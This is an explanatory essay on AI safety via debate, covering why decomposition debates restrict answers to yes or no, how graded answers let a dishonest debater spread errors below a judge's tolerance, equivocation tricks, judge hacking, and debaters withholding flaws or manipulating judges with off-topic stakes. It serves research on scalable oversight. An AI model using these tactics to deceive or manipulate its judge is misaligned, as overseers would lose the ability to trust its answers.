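# Yes-or-No Answers in Debate by Decomposition: Why the Restriction Is Made and What Graded Answers Break

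## How a debate breaks a question into parts

In AI safety research, debate is a game in which two players argue for competing answers to a question before a judge, whose verdict decides their payoffs. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to check directly. The players are AI systems, often two copies of the same one. The judge is a person, or a program that imitates a person's verdicts, and the scheme assumes that the judge is weaker than the players. The winner is rewarded during training, so if true answers win more often than false ones, training should push the systems towards true answers.

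The proposed reason that true answers would win, even though the judge cannot check them, is that the players split the original question into smaller ones. They choose one of these, split it again, and continue until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. The mathematical versions of this game usually require every smaller question to have a binary answer, meaning yes or no, with exactly one of the two correct. Many ordinary questions do not have binary answers.

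### The rules

In the 2018 game, both players see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains exactly what the other loses. The rules don't require the players to stay on the point. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in late 2019, describes debates between humans in which the dishonest player dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and drew attention away from the weak part of the argument.

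They fixed this by writing the splitting into the rules. In each round, both players support their position with two to four claims, and the whole argument must fit in 250 characters. Each player may then object to any of the other's claims, or to how the claims fit together. The player under attack either concedes an objection or challenges it. One of the challenged objections becomes the entire subject of the next round, which follows the same steps. The debate stops at a fixed depth, or earlier if no challenged objection remains. The judge decides only the last round, and its winner wins the whole debate.

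A subclaim is a proposed answer to one of the smaller questions. Recursion is the step of making one subclaim the subject of the next round, and a leaf is a claim small enough for the judge to check directly. Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a toy debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The honest player says 8 and the dishonest player says 9. To defend this answer, the dishonest player has to say where the primes are, and claims that 5 of them are at or below 10. The honest player objects that there are only 4, and the next round is about that range. The dishonest player then claims that there are 2 primes from 6 to 10, and the honest player says there is one. The judge can settle this by checking those five numbers, of which only 7 is prime.

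A composition rule gives the answer to a question from the answers to its sub-questions. In the prime debate the rule is addition, because the number of primes up to 20 is the number up to 10 plus the number from 11 to 20. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the rule as a small program that reads the question, its sub-questions and their yes-or-no answers, and returns a yes or a no. The simplest case is a claim that a long computation contains no mistake. If the computation is split in half, the claim is true exactly when both halves contain no mistake, so the rule is the logical AND. After repeated halving, each leaf is a single step of the computation.

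A player may offer subclaims that are all true but do not support the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* therefore adds a sub-question to every argument, roughly "given these answers, which side's overall answer is better?" The honest player can then recurse on the inference when every stated fact is correct.

Questions outside mathematics split less neatly, but the same idea applies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an example in which one AI system writes a large software change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, saying that a library it calls does not behave that way. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A human judge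 can then look up the version number without having read the rest of the code.

### Why one path can be enough

The full argument is a tree, with the original claim at the root and the claims that are not split further at the leaves. If every claim splits in two for twenty levels, the tree has more than a million leaves. The judge sees one leaf and the twenty choices that led to it.

If the root claim is false and the composition rule is sound, at least one subclaim must be false, and the opponent can recurse on it. The same holds at each level until the players reach a false leaf, which the judge can recognise as false. If the root claim is true and its defender has split it into true subclaims at every level, every path the opponent can choose ends at a true leaf. In both cases, the verdict on the leaf matches the truth of the root claim. This holds for yes-or-no claims, but with other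 kinds of answer an error at the root may not reach the leaf.

How much the judge learns from a leaf depends on who chose the path to it. If one leaf in a million is false, a leaf picked at random will almost certainly look fine, so the judge learns almost nothing from it. A leaf is much better evidence if it was picked by an opponent who was searching for the flaw and who loses by failing to find it. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes described one debater as holding a tree in their head while the other traverses it looking for a flawed leaf. Barnes added that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if we assume that the losing side played reasonably and raised the criticisms that mattered.

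Irving and colleagues make the same point with the question of where to go on holiday, which has no obvious tree. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument without listing the beaches, the prices or the weather in February. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she should have used it, so the judge may treat the line she chose as her best one. A player who changes course loses for the same reason. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", she would have admitted that Alaska could not be defended. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, yet a novice can learn something about the moves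 two strong players chose from a single game between them.

So the players have to be good enough to find the flaw, which assumes they have a lot of computing power. A suitable tree must also exist for them to search. The idea that people can solve hard problems through many small, separate pieces of thinking is called factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) traces to Ought, a research organisation. Rohin Shah, commenting on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, a human can either answer any question correctly or split it into sub-questions and combine their answers into the right one. In the weak version, every correct answer has a tree in which a human can verify each leaf, and each higher step given the answers below it, without ever approving a wrong answer based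 on correct sub-answers. According to Shah, debate needs only the weak version, because finding the tree is the debaters' job.

### A judge that outputs one bit

The yes-or-no form comes from the mathematical model of debate. To find out how much a weak judge could learn from strong debaters, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. H must run in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, but the debaters may compute for as long as they like.

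On its own, the judge H can answer the questions in the class P, which are those a fast algorithm can solve. If Alice can give H a piece of evidence x, H can settle questions of the form "there exists an x that H accepts", which make up the class NP. A filled-in sudoku grid is evidence of this kind, since it is slow to find but quick to check. If Bob can then reply with y, the form becomes "there exists an x such that, for all y, H accepts". Alice chooses x to make H say yes, and Bob chooses y to make it say no. Each further turn adds another "there exists" for Alice or another "for all" for Bob.

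A small example shows how a sentence of this kind becomes a debate. Let x, y and z each be 0 or 1, and take the claim:

*There exists an x such that for all y there exists a z such that (x = 1 or y = 1) and z ≠ y.*

Alice defends the claim and Bob attacks it. She picks x, he picks y, she picks z, and the judge then puts the three values into the condition. Alice should open with x = 1, which makes the first half of the condition true whatever Bob does. She then picks z = 1 if Bob picks y = 0, and z = 0 if he picks y = 1. Either way, the judge checks one line and finds it true. If she had opened with x = 0, Bob could have picked y = 0, and she would have lost whatever z she picked.

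If the condition is instead "z = x and z ≠ y", the sentence is false, and Bob can win whatever x Alice chooses by setting y equal to x. Alice then needs a z that both equals x and differs from it. In both games, the player who is right about the sentence can force a win.

The judge could have tried all eight combinations of three variables, but three hundred variables have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The debate still takes only three hundred moves and one check. When the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the questions that optimal play can settle are those in the class PSPACE, the yes-or-no questions that a computer can decide with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues list some examples: who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play, what state a simulation reaches after exponentially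 many steps if each state is small enough to write down, and how many objects in an exponentially large collection pass some quick test. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines because a standard textbook result already turns every such problem into a sentence of alternating "there exists" and "for all".

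They offered this as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The analogy showed that a weak judge need not limit the answers.

The idea of a fast verifier hearing arguments from competing provers with unlimited computing power is older than AI debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite work on it by Chandra and co-authors in 1981 and by Feige and Kilian in 1997. Complexity theory usually represents a problem as a "language", the set of all inputs for which the answer is yes, and the debate literature adopted that convention. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, the first player's opening statement, the correct answer to every sub-question and the human judgement at the bottom of the decomposition are each a single bit.

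The verdict, that Alice or Bob wins, is easy to confuse with the answer under dispute, because both can be binary. In the holiday debate the verdict is binary but the answers are places. In the mathematical model the two coincide, because Alice wins under optimal play exactly when the sentence is true. Irving and colleagues considered letting the judge award any score between −1 and 1, though they noted that it was unclear how to ask people for such scores. That would change the verdict, and allowing more than two answers is a separate change.

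### Three things "graded" can mean

People who want to loosen the answers may have any of three things in mind.

An answer is graded if it can be more or less close to correct, as a quantity can. The correct answer to "How many primes are there up to 20?" is 8, and 9 is a closer wrong answer than 30. A probability is also a graded answer when the question asks for one, such as what share of throws of a loaded die will come up six. Graded answers cause a problem in debate when a player spreads an error over many parts, so that no single part is wrong by enough for the judge to notice.

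A graded answer may instead express a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 in a claim that is itself true or false. For example, an engineer may give a 70% chance that a bridge will hold under a certain load. The bridge will either hold or not, and a test would move the engineer's credence close to 0 or 1. Barnes and Christiano found that their debaters needed to state credences, because even an honest expert is unsure of some subclaims. Credences are difficult to score, however, because if the bridge holds, that outcome does not show whether 70% was a better answer than 90%.

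Or they may mean a degree of truth, a value between 0 and 1 for how true a claim is. Suppose the claim is that a man with a little hair is bald. The judge can count every hair on the man's head and still hesitate, so the judge is not ignorant in the way the engineer is. Philosophers disagree about whether truth comes in degrees, but if it does, "he is bald" might be 0.6 true. A debate about him can then go wrong even when both players are honest and know all the facts, because the judge at the leaf has to say yes or no and neither may be correct.

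The same number can stand for any of the three. "0.7" might be the measured share of sixes from a badly loaded die, the engineer's confidence in the bridge, or the extent to which a man with thinning hair counts as bald. A more careful measurement could correct the share of sixes, and a load test would replace the engineer's 0.7 with something near 0 or 1, but neither kind of evidence would settle whether the man is bald.

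## Why the two debaters should hold opposite answers

Suppose Alice says that a bridge will hold under a certain load, and Bob says that it will not. Their answers are exclusive, meaning that at most one is correct, because the bridge cannot both hold and fail. They are also exhaustive, meaning that at least one is correct, because the bridge must do one or the other. So exactly one debater is right, although the judge does not yet know which.

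Opposite answers suit a zero-sum game, since the players never both deserve a reward or both deserve a penalty. The judge also knows before the debate starts that one of the players can win without lying.

Barnes and colleagues instructed their judges to presume that at least one debater would say nothing false or misleading. Opposite yes-or-no answers guarantee only that one of them is correct, and a debater can defend a correct answer with a false argument. Alice, for example, might be right about the bridge but wrong about the steel. Still, the stronger assumption makes judging much easier.

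If both debaters accept a claim, the judge can take it as true, because the honest one would otherwise have objected. In the debate about primes, the dishonest player's figures imply there are 4 primes from 11 to 20. This is correct, so the honest player doesn't object and the judge never has to check those numbers. If the judge finds compelling evidence that one debater has lied, that debater loses the whole debate. Barnes and colleagues thought it much easier to spot evidence of a lie than to weigh the overall strength of two arguments.

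A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* explained that when the debaters give different answers, the judge doesn't know which to trust. The judge can rely on an answer only if it goes unchallenged.

Nothing guarantees that either player is honest. Barnes and colleagues defended the assumption by appealing to the players' incentives. If a judge who follows the instruction prefers an honest opponent more than half the time against every dishonest strategy, then honesty is the best way to play. How the judge behaves when both players lie doesn't change this.

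Early in training, though, both systems are far from the best way to play and will say false things. A judge who reliably rewards only complete honesty may then give them no reason to lie a little less. Barnes and colleagues raised this concern themselves. One commenter replied that the systems might still have a reason to lie less, since the player who lies more blatantly will usually get caught first. But that depends on judges punishing lies about side issues, and a player about to lose a point will immediately argue that it is irrelevant.

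### When both debaters can be wrong

Two debaters can hold answers that exclude each other and both be wrong. One physics question in the OpenAI experiments was about a floating ice cube containing an air bubble. The debaters had to say whether melting would raise the water level, lower it or leave it unchanged. These three answers cover every case, but two debaters can defend only two of them. If the level does not change, and one debater argues that it rises and the other that it falls, the judge will pick a wrong answer.

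Barnes and colleagues avoided this by always giving one debater the correct answer, which experimenters can do only if they know it. Even then, while preparing the dishonest side of several promising questions, they realised that the questions were underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer to each.

When the answer is a quantity, it is normal for both debaters to be wrong. Suppose the loaded die comes up six on 0.7 of its throws, and Alice says 0.6 while Bob says 0.8. They are equally far off, and the judge still has to choose one. If Bob had said 0.75, he would be closer, but his win would show only that he was closer than Alice, not that the share is 0.75.

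The judge's two shortcuts now give bad results. Alice and Bob can both accept that the share is not 0.7, and the judge would then take this false claim as true. And if one proven falsehood decides the debate, a debater who says 0.2 can beat one who says 0.69 by correctly showing that the share is not 0.69. To avoid this, the judge would have to compare the sizes of the errors, which again means weighing one case against the other.

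This problem appears when the debaters' answers are themselves numbers. A credence alone does not cause it. If the judge is 70% confident that the bridge will hold, either "yes" or "no" is still the right answer, so exactly one debater is right. Degrees of truth are a different case, as the example of the balding man showed.

Another way to get opposite answers is to let only one player choose freely. A proposer gives an answer, and a critic argues that it is wrong. Whatever the proposal is, exactly one of them is right. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) describes experiments with this setup. But if the proposal is an exact quantity, the critic will nearly always be right, unless the judge allows some margin of error.

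### When the debaters choose their own answers

In the original scheme, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes it, each system produces its own answer. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) gives a good reason for this, the hope that a system free to choose its position will find it easier to win with a true one and so learn to answer honestly. It adds that such training also encourages systems to persuade the judge, which is not the same as being honest.

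Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, asked whether any sensible way of judging would produce this honesty. Suppose the second player answers after the first and has to give a different answer. A good first player will take the best answer and leave the second with a worse one. A judge who knows this can guess who is lying from the order alone.

Demski illustrated the trouble with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and must find the sum of a long list. The first player says 92. The second says 91, and explains that one half of the list adds up to 50 and the other to 41. The first player should now give its own sums for the two halves and let the opponent attack one of them. In Demski's parody, it refuses and wins without giving any reason for 92, because the judge already trusts whoever speaks first and any detail would only give the opponent something to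 attack.

If first speakers usually tell the truth, the judge can reasonably trust the first speaker. But the first speaker then has no reason to keep telling the truth.

If the debaters answer at the same time, neither has this advantage, but they may give the same answer. They are often copies of one neural network, so they tend to agree both early in training, when they make the same mistakes, and late, when both have found the right answer. When they agree, the judge has no dispute to settle, and the debaters learn very little.

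Paul Christiano replied by describing how to judge when time is limited. If no time remains, the judge should make a best guess. If time remains and nobody challenges anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended each of their statements in a debate one step shorter. If somebody challenges a claim, the rest of the debate is about that claim only. Under these norms, a debater who gives reasons beats one who gives none, so the debater who refuses to support 92 would lose.

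Christiano also expected judges to be cautious at the end of a debate. If a debater says "X because Y and Z" with no steps left, the judge should not accept X unless Y, Z and the inference are self-evident. "I don't know but I suspect X" would then be a better answer than "definitely X".

However, two different answers may both survive, and Christiano called what to infer from this "basically the open research question". In practice, the OpenAI team told judges to assume that both answers were reasonable. The winner was usually the debater whose arguments were simple enough to support conclusively in the time available. That assumption may be workable, but it gives the judge less information than knowing that exactly one of two answers is true.

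Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the 2020 discussion, was surprised that anyone would let the debaters choose their own answers. Kosoy had always pictured a yes-or-no question, with one debater arguing for yes and the other for no. Demski agreed that assigning sides greatly reduced the problem. The speaking order no longer reveals who is right, and the debaters cannot both pick the same answer.

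The drawback of requiring opposite answers is that one system in every debate must defend a falsehood, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which both players simply tell the truth. Demski thought the question then became whether enough debate would usually expose false claims. Demski had also heard an objection from Misha Yagudin that the best answer to a complex question is often "it depends".

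Kosoy also tried to make free answers work. In one version, the judge states a probability *p*₁ that the first player's answer is correct and *p*₂ that the second player's is. The first player receives *p*₁ − *p*₂ and the second receives *p*₂ − *p*₁, so both receive zero if they give the same answer. Demski objected that players who agreed would learn nothing. Kosoy thought that a learning system would keep looking for something that scored more than zero, but granted that the players would have less reason to look for flaws in an answer they shared.

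Kosoy also noticed that as the answers get better, the judge may get used to giving high probabilities and stop checking the arguments. A yes-or-no debate does not have this problem, because one side is always wrong and the judge cannot tell in advance which. I think this is the most interesting point in the exchange, since it gives assigned sides an advantage even when the players are good and mostly honest.

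Rohin Shah proposed a simpler remedy for when both debaters give the same answer, which was to draw new answers or move on to another question. Demski replied that agreement is poor evidence of a good answer when the debaters are the same network, and that moving on would teach the systems nothing about questions they agree on. Drawing again on the same question might take a very long time to produce different answers. Shah then suggested importance sampling, which means deliberately picking differing answers and correcting for how unlikely the system was to give them. A bonus for varied answers, phased out as training progresses, could also help. Demski accepted that some version of this would probably work.

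There are ways to stop two debaters from giving the same answer, but these methods don't make one of the answers correct. If the systems draw again until Alice says 0.6 and Bob says 0.8, both are wrong because the share of sixes is still 0.7.

### Debating two unrelated claims

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, proposed dropping the shared question. One side defends claim A and the other defends claim B, and the two claims may be unrelated. Each side also criticises the other's defence, and the judge decides which side did better.

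In Demski's account of the proposal, even answers to the same question may be hard to compare. If the question is about large-scale irrigation, one debater may answer in terms of fluid mechanics and the other in terms of who should benefit from state-funded infrastructure. It isn't obvious whether these answers conflict. If the debaters make unrelated claims, nobody has to decide whether two answers are the same or exclude each other.

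The systems would learn only to defend and criticise claims, so users would have to phrase their requests as claims. Someone who wants to build a rocket could ask the system to defend the claim that they will follow the first suggestion it makes in that defence. A comment on the writeup by Barnes and colleagues credits Garrabrant with a similar trick for yes-or-no debates, which is to ask "Should I eat for dinner whatever you think I should eat?"

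Shah pointed out that the safety argument relies on two equally matched players looking for flaws in each other's arguments, which they can do without sharing a question. But Shah also thought a shared question made the answers easier to compare. Without one, the judge also loses the presumption of honesty, because two unrelated claims can both be true or both be false.

### Whether the game has to be zero-sum

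Vojtěch Kovařík's *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020) argues against rewarding both debaters when both are right, or penalising both when both are wrong, though doing so seems natural. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but will keep quiet if confusion makes both debaters lose, and the judge may then approve the flawed proposal.

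Kovařík thought that almost any departure from opposed payoffs would create a conflict between exposing flaws and protecting the players' combined reward.

Opposed payoffs do not always prevent the debaters from cooperating. A commenter noted that two players with opposite goals can still cooperate if they have different beliefs. Kovařík agreed, and gave the example of someone who wants to eat what they believe is chocolate and an enemy who helps them eat it, believing it is poison. Kovařík expected such cooperation to be rare between copies of the same system, because they would share most of their beliefs.

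Demski reached the opposite conclusion about payoffs in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In Demski's game, the judge scores every turn. A player earns 1 point for an objection that seems to defeat the previous argument, and the player who made that argument loses 2. In the example, someone who found $100 asks how to spend it. One AI suggests a kitten. The other objects that the person's next apartment may not allow pets, and recommends donuts for the office. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The second concedes.

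The penalty is larger than the reward because a beaten player may be tempted to lie. Suppose the debate ends after each turn with probability *p*, and the opponent exposes the lie if it continues. If the penalty were 1 point, a lie would earn 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* on average, which is more than the zero a player gets for conceding. With a penalty of 2, it earns 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the beaten player should concede.

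Demski saw a further advantage in a game where both players can be honest. If researchers had a tool that detected lying inside a neural network, they could penalise every lie it found. Doing this in an ordinary debate would disrupt the training, because one player is supposed to defend a wrong answer.

Shah wasn't persuaded that the unequal payoffs helped. The first player could open with a lie, and the second might not challenge it for fear of losing 2 points to a dishonest reply. Shah argued that ordinary zero-sum scoring already favours honesty, as long as some honest arguments have no convincing rebuttal and the debate is long enough to reach them. If every argument has a convincing rebuttal, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium.

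Demski largely conceded the point. According to a note added to the essay, it provides little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring, and according to a summary in the comments, the claimed benefit needs "some pretty weird assumptions" under which debate looks doomed anyway. Shah withdrew a separate claim that Demski's assumptions imply the weak version of factored cognition. Demski still thought that lies might be harder to find than honest objections during training, even if a convincing lie always exists. That would be a reason for optimism about debate, but it would apply to zero-sum scoring too.

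### Answers that ignore the question

Free answers also let a debater change the subject. Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* that very capable debaters would usually do so. A human judge cares about more than the rules of the debate. If the stakes are high enough, the judge will choose whichever verdict seems best for the world, and a capable debater can always raise the stakes.

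Collman's example is the question "What is 2 + 2?" Alice says 4. Bob describes something people could do immediately to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues convincingly that rewarding his answer would be best for the world. Bob could add "4" to his answer, but if answers have a maximum length, the most valuable answer that fits will rarely depend on the question.

A reader objected that the judge has seen both answers and can use Bob's advice while declaring Alice the winner. Collman replied that the verdict also trains the system. Suppose someone in a burning building asks when to have lunch, and one debater warns about the fire while the other recommends one o'clock. A judge who rewards the second debater trains the system to answer the question about lunch instead of warning about the fire.

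The information debaters would offer might be valuable, but Collman worries that the people training the system could no longer steer it by choosing the questions. They would also find it hard to tell whether a judge rewarded an off-topic answer for a good reason or because a debater had manipulated the judge. Collman was more than 99% confident that this was an issue for optimal play with judges who care about consequences, but much less sure when it would matter in practice.

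Choosing a judge who always follows the rules may not help, since a capable debater might persuade the judge to break them. Limiting the answers to yes or no, or to a fixed list, works better. The judge could still choose the wrong option because of its consequences, but Collman thought the limit would remove the problem in practice. The limit would also make the system much less useful for questions without a known set of answers, which users might have to approach through a long series of smaller questions. The system could even be unsafe if the only safe reply was to point out that the question rested on a misunderstanding.

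## How yes-or-no answers keep an error traceable, and how graded ones lose it

When two debaters hold opposite answers, the judge must decide from a single leaf which of them is wrong. A wrong yes-or-no answer stays completely wrong down to the leaf, but an error in a quantity can shrink at every split until the judge no longer notices it.

### Following a wrong answer to a leaf

When a question splits into sub-questions with correct answers *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, the composition rule, *f*, turns these into the correct answer to the question. A dishonest debater gives a different answer, *a*, and must support it with sub-answers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on.

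The opponent applies *f* to the stated sub-answers. If the result isn't *a*, the subclaims don't support the conclusion, and the judge can confirm this by applying *f* too. If the result is *a*, at least one sub-answer must be wrong, because *f* returns the correct answer when all the sub-answers are right. The opponent then recurses on a wrong one.

The same step works on that subclaim and on every one below it, until the players reach either a composition step that fails or a leaf with a wrong answer. If the answers are binary, a wrong leaf is a "yes" where the truth is "no", or the reverse, so the judge never has to decide whether the error is large enough to matter.

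An opponent can trace a wrong conclusion to a wrong sub-answer however sensitive the rule is. For example, the rule might return yes when an odd number of 100 sub-answers are yes. A debater can then reverse the conclusion by changing one sub-answer and leaving the other 99 correct. An opponent who knows the correct answers can still attack that sub-answer, which is as wrong as the conclusion.

In a debate about physics or holidays, nobody has written *f* down, so the judge can't apply it. The debaters instead rely on the extra sub-question about which side's overall answer is better. If the conclusion is false but every stated fact is true, the dishonest debater must have answered that sub-question wrongly, so the opponent always has a wrong answer to recurse on.

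In the debate about primes, the dishonest player can avoid being caught in either a false subclaim or a false inference if they can choose what "between" means after hearing the objection. The player claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second subclaim is true, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but adding the two counts is a false inference because 5 is counted twice. If "between" excludes 5, the counts can be added, but the second subclaim is false because 7 is the only prime in that range.

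Barnes and colleagues dealt with this through cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from when the opponent made the statement, so the copy doesn't know which objection is coming. In the primes debate, the copy replies that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the honest player attacks the count. If the copy had included 5, the honest player would have attacked the inference.

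In the physics debates, this trick was harder to expose. One dishonest argument was that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water spills out only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases, and it doesn't. Barnes and colleagues found that honest debaters could not reliably explain this to a judge in a few lines. To trace an error, then, every subclaim must keep one meaning as well as have one correct answer.

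### How a quantity loses its error

A graded sub-answer can be slightly wrong, and how much this affects the result depends on the composition rule. Let *L* be the maximum factor by which the rule can magnify the largest error among the subclaims (a Lipschitz constant). If every subclaim is within δ of its correct value, the result is within *L*δ of the correct result.

Now suppose the result is off by *e*. If every subclaim were off by less than *e*/*L*, the result would be off by less than *e*. So at least one subclaim must be off by *e*/*L* or more, but the opponent can't count on finding a larger error. Each further split divides the guaranteed error by *L* again, so after *d* levels it is *e*/*L*ᵈ.

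The judge has a tolerance *t*, the largest error in a leaf that the judge will let pass or cannot detect. The honest player can be sure of winning only when *e*/*L*ᵈ is greater than *t*, so the judge may accept an original answer with an error as large as *t* × *L*ᵈ.

For a sum of *q* parts, *L* = *q*, because raising every part by δ raises the total by *q*δ. A dishonest debater does best by spreading the error evenly. Suppose a contractor sends a million invoices totalling £40 million when the correct total is £39 million. If the contractor has added £1 to each invoice, an auditor who tolerates a £1 error will approve any invoice the opponent chooses. The formula gives the same result, since halving the pile twenty times makes *L*ᵈ equal to 2²⁰, or about a million. That leaves an error of about £1 in each leaf.

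A product of *q* numbers between 0 and 1 also has *L* = *q*. With two factors, the error is

*a*₁*a*₂ − *v*₁*v*₂ = *a*₁(*a*₂ − *v*₂) + *v*₂(*a*₁ − *v*₁).

Neither *a*₁ nor *v*₂ is greater than 1, so the error in the product is at most the sum of the errors in the factors. Each further factor adds at most its own error. The total error comes close to this limit if all the factors are close to 1 and all the errors have the same sign.

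Other rules don't magnify errors. A chain's strength is the minimum of the strengths of its links. If an engineer overstates it by 20 kilograms, they must have overstated the strength of the weakest link by at least 20 kilograms, and the opponent can point to that link. The same reasoning applies to a maximum, such as the finishing time of the slowest of several jobs. Averages have *L* = 1 too. If the stated average height in a school is 3 centimetres too high, the stated average for at least one class must be at least 3 centimetres too high. Debaters can split answers like these many times without the error getting smaller.

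An average keeps its error when a sum does not, even though an average is just a sum divided by *q*, because the two differ in which errors count as large. The contractor's average invoice is wrong by a pound, and so is each leaf, so the error has not shrunk. It seems to shrink only when someone compares that pound with the million pounds missing from the total.

Measuring errors as percentages can therefore keep them traceable in some sums. If every part is positive and the judge can check each one to within 1%, the total is correct to within 1%, however many parts there are. The contractor's total is 2.6% too high, so at least one invoice must be at least 2.6% too high, and an auditor who checks to within 1% will catch it. This guarantee fails when the calculation involves subtraction. A firm with a revenue of 100 and costs of 99 can double its stated profit by overstating its revenue by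 1%.

Percentage errors also build up in a product. Suppose parcels pass through 100 depots, and the debaters disagree about what share of the parcels arrive undamaged. The dishonest debater says each depot handles 0.999 of its parcels without damage, when the true share is 0.99. For the whole route, the claimed share is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, while the true share is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. The difference shrinks as the opponent narrows the dispute to shorter stretches of the route.

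| Depots in dispute | Claimed share undamaged | True share undamaged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.366 | 0.539 |
| 50 | 0.951 | 0.605 | 0.346 |
| 25 | 0.975 | 0.778 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.009 |

The debaters began by comparing a good delivery service with a terrible one and ended by comparing two depots that look almost the same. The judge might send 100 test parcels through the last depot. If the true share of parcels that arrive undamaged is 0.99, all 100 will do so about 37% of the time. If it is 0.999, they will about 90% of the time. A test with no damaged parcels is therefore only weak evidence for the dishonest debater's claim, but it gives the judge no reason to reject it.

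The trick would fail if the judge had a complete record of every parcel. The record would show 0.990 instead of 0.999, and any difference between the two is enough to trace the error. The tracing argument doesn't depend on binary answers until the judge reaches the leaf. Exact numbers are therefore as safe as yes-or-no answers, and the tolerance causes the damage.

Counts are whole numbers, so when a count is wrong, at least one half of the split must be off by 1 or more. An error of 1 in a count of a million items therefore can't shrink to a millionth after twenty halvings, as the formula would allow. If the debaters continue down to a single number, the answer to "how many primes are there here?" is 0 or 1, which is equivalent to no or yes. So the debate about primes works even though its answers are quantities.

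The shares in the parcel example are graded answers. If 0.999 were instead a debater's credence in each of 100 yes-or-no claims, each leaf would be true or false, and one true leaf could not show that 0.999 was too high. Prover-estimator debate, which assigns probabilities to yes-or-no claims, relies on stability, meaning that small changes in those probabilities change the conclusion only a little.

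### When the debaters can only estimate

The debaters' own uncertainty can hide an error even if the judge has no tolerance. In a 2019 example, Barnes and colleagues imagine a debate about how many items in a very long list pass a certain test. The debaters can count exactly in stretches up to length *C*. For most longer stretches they have only an estimate, which is right on average but has random error. They do know the correct count for the whole list, *y*, and the dishonest debater claims it is *y* + *k*.

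To defend this, the dishonest debater estimates the counts for the two halves. The estimates add up to about *y*, which is *k* short of the claim, so the debater adds half the shortfall to each. Both halves are now about *k*/2 too high. The honest debater knows that the total is wrong, but can't estimate accurately enough to show which half is wrong, and has to choose one at random. The dishonest debater then splits the error in the same way again, leaving about *k*/4, then *k*/8, and so on.

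If *k* is 16, the average error falls to 1 after four splits and to 1/64 after ten. Counts are whole numbers, so an average error of 1/64 means that roughly 16 of the 1,024 final stretches have a count that is one too high, and the rest are correct. A random path will reach one of the wrong counts about 1.6% of the time. Barnes and colleagues conclude that the honest debater will probably find nothing if the number of splits is much larger than log₂ of the number of errors.

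The estimates become more accurate as the stretches get shorter, but their errors may shrink more slowly than the surplus. If the random errors behave like those of a sum of many independent parts, halving a stretch divides the typical error by about 1.4, while the dishonest debater divides the surplus by 2. The surplus then becomes harder to detect at each split, until the stretches are short enough to count exactly.

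The tracing argument still holds in this debate, which is about whole numbers and has an exact final count, because at least one half is always wrong. But the opponent also has to know which half, and here neither debater does, so the debate may look like an exception to the rule that exact numbers are safe. Making the answers binary would not solve this problem, because yes-or-no claims can also contain flaws that nobody can locate.

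### Finding the first wrong step in a computation

Cryptographers were using the tracing argument to check outsourced computations several years before anyone proposed AI debate. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a method called refereed delegation, in which a client with a weak computer sends the same program to several servers. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one server is honest. A referee, who can be the client, plays the part of the judge.

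*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains the observation that the method relies on. If two servers start a program in the same state and finish in different states, there must be a step that both began in the same state but ended in different states. A state is everything in the computer's memory at one moment. The referee finds the step by bisection, asking both servers for their state halfway through. If the two states match, the referee searches the second half, and if they differ, the first half. A program with a billion steps takes about thirty rounds. The referee then runs that step, which at least one of the servers must have got wrong.

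The referee can compare the servers' states without reading them. Each server sends a hash, a short value it calculates from its whole state, and in practice nobody can find two different states with the same hash. So each round of the search asks only a yes-or-no question, whether the two hashes match.

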